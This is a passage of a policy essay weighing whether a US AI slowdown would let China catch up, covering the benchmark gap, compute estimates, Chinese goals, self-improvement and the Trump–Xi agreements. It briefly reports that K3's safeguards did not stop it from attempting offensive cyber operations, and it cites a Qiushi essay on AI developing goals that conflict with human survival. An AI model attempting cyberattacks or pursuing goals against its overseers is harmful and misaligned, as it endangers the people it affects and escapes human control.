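These results suggest that China was about four to eight months behind in mid-2026, with a smaller gap on popular tests and a larger one on hard or unfamiliar ones. That lead is too small to support the 2023 argument, because a six-month delay would use up most or all of it, whereas a three-year lead could absorb the delay.

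People who define winning as market share have a further reason to worry, because Chinese models are cheap. Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and finished ahead of it in one popular ranking.

### Whether heavy rules and fast progress go together

Sheehan's June 2026 argument that regulation and competition are compatible doesn't depend on China being far behind. Sheehan recalls that when China's generative AI rules took effect in 2023, its best models trailed badly and the gap looked likely to widen. The gap narrowed under those rules, which were much heavier than anything in Trump's testing order.

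Toner, Xiao and Ding treated China's rules as a handicap, which concedes to opponents of regulation that heavy rules can slow companies down. Sheehan, by contrast, treats them as a burden that Chinese companies carried while catching up. These views are compatible if the handicap was real but small, or if it shrank as the rules softened. The 2023 article allowed for this by saying that carefully designed regulation "need not obstruct innovation".

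Sheehan says that regulation didn't produce China's progress and that Washington shouldn't simply copy Beijing. So the Chinese record refutes only the strong claim that a heavily regulated industry can't keep up. It doesn't show how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules, but some spent months waiting for approval, which suggests that they would have moved somewhat faster.

The record is harder to interpret because Beijing softened its rules during the years when China caught up, and did so because it wanted to catch up. A prominent Chinese AI scholar summed up the thinking in the title of an analysis that Singer and Sheehan quote, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". American opponents of regulation could make the same argument. Chinese officials seem at least to have believed that their first draft would set China back. But the final rules were still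 strict and Chinese companies caught up anyway, so the record is still evidence against the claim that a mild American testing law would lose the race.

A more serious objection is that China's rules mostly restrict the content that models produce. Testing whether a chatbot can break into a bank may take longer than asking it about Tiananmen Square, and may need scarcer experts. The government has added other concerns since 2023, including psychological harm and job losses, and 16 Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments around the time of R1's release. These steps don't seem to have done much about hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. China's AI rules are the world's most burdensome, yet they evidently leave the dangers that worry American safety campaigners largely unaddressed, so China's experience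 is weak evidence of the burden that rules aimed at those dangers would impose.

The Chinese test is relevant to American proposals because, like the test in Trump's order, it delays releases rather than training. China also screens training data, and so regulates development more closely than the American order does. On that point the comparison supports Sheehan, since Chinese companies faced the more intrusive rule.

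A country that is behind may also be able to make up time lost to regulation by copying the leader, an option the leader doesn't have. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. If copying explains much of China's progress, China caught up under heavy rules partly because American companies had light ones.

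One recent delay gives some idea of how much copying matters. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one source's account of one model, and Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. Still, the account fits the 2023 cyclist comparison rather well.

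Because of this dependence, the AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown might slow China too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) try to work out how much. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which the measured gap doesn't show because it mixes the two sources of progress.

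Sheehan replies to all these doubts that people pay too much attention to regulation because it is the factor governments control. He thinks access to capital, researchers and compute matters far more. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build on a large scale. American companies have much more money and compute. He thinks this is why they regained some of their lead over the past year, and that it favours them whatever rules Washington adopts.

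The latest chip restrictions support his argument. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times. China's approval process also delayed some companies by several months, but mainly when it was new, whereas a shortage of compute would delay every model until the company found more chips.

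Sheehan's distinction between rules and fundamentals isn't absolute, though. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025, and Singer and Sheehan list regulatory scrutiny among the reasons, along with slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty. Export controls are also government policy, and they work by limiting compute. A rule can matter a great deal if it affects how much money or compute a company can use. The testing and reporting laws Sheehan had in mind in June 2026 barely affect either. The speed limits Amodei proposed that autumn would restrict how fast companies could use the advantages Sheehan is counting on, and China has never imposed anything like them on its own companies.

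## Is China racing towards the same goal?

An American slowdown would let China overtake the United States only if Chinese companies had the computing power to keep going, and if they or their government wanted to, which is harder to measure.

### How much compute China has

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that the site has compute equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the machines could draw, and estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were installed. The estimated total is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and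 the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, but even the top of its range, 141,000 H100s, would be about an eighth of Colossus 2.

Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap in compute between the US and China. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put total American compute at roughly seven times China's, while Parrack put it at about nine times.

China has plenty of buildings and electricity but is short of chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to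 the processor. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in memory supply will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to triple over the same years, which would cancel much of Huawei's gain.

Chinese companies also have less to spend. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, or about nine times as much per company per year.

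### What narrows the gap

Chinese companies have made up some of the difference with smuggled American chips, chips they rent in other countries, and distillation. Washington and the American labs moved against all three in November 2026, according to commentator Michael Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026). The November rule on renting chips abroad also restricts chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government fears buyers will divert them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

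Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much enforcement could matter. If Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers, the gap between American and Chinese compute peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls to between three and five times by 2030. If he enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200, the gap reaches 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it could be anywhere from five to 17 times, depending on how many chips China makes itself. Even under strict controls, the American advantage could be much smaller in 2030 than in 2027. If there is to be a slowdown, that favours an early one over a late one.

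In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' requests is less demanding than training a frontier model, though. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made processors, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether that is technically plausible as an open question.

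American companies also help Chinese developers by using their models. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese open models, according to a congressional report that The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). When an American company runs such a model on rented servers, it uses American chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage thus helps Chinese models spread. This matters a lot to anyone who, like Sacks, defines winning as market share. But it does little to help Chinese developers build the most capable model, because free downloads bring them no chips and little money.

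### What Beijing wants from AI

China's government puts most of its effort into spreading AI through the economy. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists about China's aims. One of them, Sheehan, told him that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer. In August 2025, the State Council published the AI Plus plan, which set targets of 70% penetration for AI-equipped devices and software agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government mainly concerned with AGI would probably choose other targets.

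The Communist Party used similar language in its October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It wanted China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI and make breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, but it set no deadline for AGI.

Beijing has not visibly pooled the country's chips into one project either. Everlyn and colleagues found more than 60 data-centre operators, and the largest cloud company leases only about a fifth of national capacity. China has a seventh of the US's compute, so a government that wanted to reach AGI first would have a strong reason to pool it. The lack of pooling is better evidence of Beijing's goals than the wording of its plans, because moving that many chips would be hard to hide, but Beijing could still pool them later.

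But Sheehan also said that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most.

Jeffrey Ding thinks that a country can gain more from spreading a technology than from inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, that many industries can use. These took decades to raise productivity, and the country that trained enough ordinary engineers to use them gained the most. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine-making skills through its factories. A century later, Japan led in parts of electronics but did not overtake the United States, which was better at spreading computing.

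If Ding is right, Beijing has chosen a sensible goal but may struggle to reach it. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he found that China ranked far lower on measures of adopting new technology than on those of inventing it. AI Plus may therefore be an attempt to fix a weakness, and its targets don't show that China is succeeding.

Ding's theory supports Scott Alexander's view that regulating the people who use AI could help China more than testing frontier models would. But Ding studied technologies that needed many trained people. AGI could do much of that work itself, in which case whoever had it first might also spread it fastest. People who expect AGI soon can accept Ding's account of electricity and still think it a poor guide to AGI.

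### What Chinese companies want

Chinese AI companies are more interested in AGI than their government's plans suggest. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a closed-door meeting with investors. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript showed that he was devoted to building AGI. The remarks are hard to dismiss as publicity because they were meant to stay private, though Liang had some reason to exaggerate, since investors like ambition.

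Other companies talk openly about recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026), who collected these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. This expectation may partly reflect China's resources, since it has many robot factories and few advanced chips.

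Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics disagrees with most China specialists and calls himself an outlier. He told Thompson that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and other labs discuss self-improvement on earnings calls. He adds that the Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers, who expect American labs to solve the hard problems of alignment (making AI do what people intend) and security, and plan to use the results.

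His account weakens the hope that Chinese companies would ignore an American slowdown because they have other goals. They would probably keep going unless Beijing stopped them or they ran out of chips. But because they follow American labs, they might not keep going at the same speed. And if they are waiting for those labs to make AI safe, the time American labs spend on safety could benefit both countries.

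Liang's ambition doesn't commit the state's money or chips, but the government could back a company quickly if AGI looked close.

### Whether there is a finish line

Helen Toner distinguishes a race, which is won by whoever reaches the finish line first, from a competition, in which countries can trade places for decades and no single moment decides the outcome. She accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, but that alone doesn't make a delay of a few months disastrous.

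The Biden officials who feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage also thought, according to Transformer, that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. They called this a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in 2014 for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. In a sceptical essay published by the Lowy Institute, a writer who studies China's technology describes two ways this might happen. A superintelligence might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or it might keep improving itself until nobody could catch up with its owner's science.

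Self-improving AI could make a short lead much more valuable. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when AI takes over its own development, and research then goes ten times as fast. Within six months, American companies would make as much progress as they would have made in five years at the old pace. Chinese AI would then start improving itself too, and research there would speed up by the same amount. Chinese companies would still be six months behind, but that gap would now equal five years of progress at the old pace. If research only doubled in speed, the gap would equal one year.

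Even a five-year lead wouldn't end the race by itself. Research would have to keep accelerating without running short of chips or time for experiments, and China would have to be unable to copy or steal the results. The leader would also have to keep control of its better AI and turn it into something China couldn't counter, before China caught up. If any of these conditions failed, the countries would be back in the competition Toner describes, though perhaps a much faster one.

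Rhodium Group calls self-improvement a spectrum, since AI companies have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently. It thinks full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, isn't possible yet but may be near. Nobody knows whether reaching it would give the leader a decisive advantage.

Sheehan accepts part of the case for racing, telling Thompson that "the prisoner's dilemma dynamic is real". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slowed down. But he doubts Bessent's view that a Chinese superintelligence would leave America permanently subservient. He says people who work on nuclear security find it very hard to believe that AI would disable a country's nuclear forces.

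His doubt about the prize also weakens the dilemma. If getting ahead meant permanent dominance, each government would always be tempted to cheat on an agreement to slow down. If it meant a year of better products and weapons, a government that feared losing control of AI might prefer to slow down as long as the other did too. Each would still need a way to check on the other, which would be difficult, but easier than dealing with a rival that always wants to cheat.

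### How China answered calls for pacing

In the summer of 2026 Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media reported some of these statements, and the Chinese government didn't respond. Then Amodei published his September essay, which also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation. Within days the foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the nationalist state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

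Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) conclude in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that officials objected mostly to how Amodei wrote about China. Beijing's earlier silence supports this conclusion, since it reacted only when someone combined a slowdown with a plan to hold China back. The foreign ministry's reply is therefore weak evidence that China would exploit an American slowdown, and no evidence that it would join one.

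Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism rather than outright rejection. Some Chinese commentators suspected Amodei's motives, and others thought the plan wouldn't work. In private conversations, some influential policy specialists said they were increasingly worried about the most advanced AI and interested in pacing as a response. This is encouraging for people who want an agreement, but these specialists don't decide how fast Chinese companies move. Those who talk to an American think tank may also be more open to the idea than their colleagues.

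On 16 November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more authoritative warning, an essay on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet, and some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The essay didn't call for slowing down. Fear of losing control of AI could lead Beijing to accept limits, but it could also make Beijing want to control the most powerful systems itself. Amodei reasons in roughly the same way about democracies.

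### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents discussed AI twice that autumn. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

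Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent gave the example that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little.

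These agreements show that the two governments can cooperate on particular dangers while they compete. The new American rule on renting chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for coordination on safety. That is weak evidence that Washington can keep tight chip controls and still hold talks. But neither agreement limits how fast companies may develop their models, so neither would stop China from using an American slowdown to catch up. Trump hasn't offered China a joint slowdown, so China hasn't rejected one.
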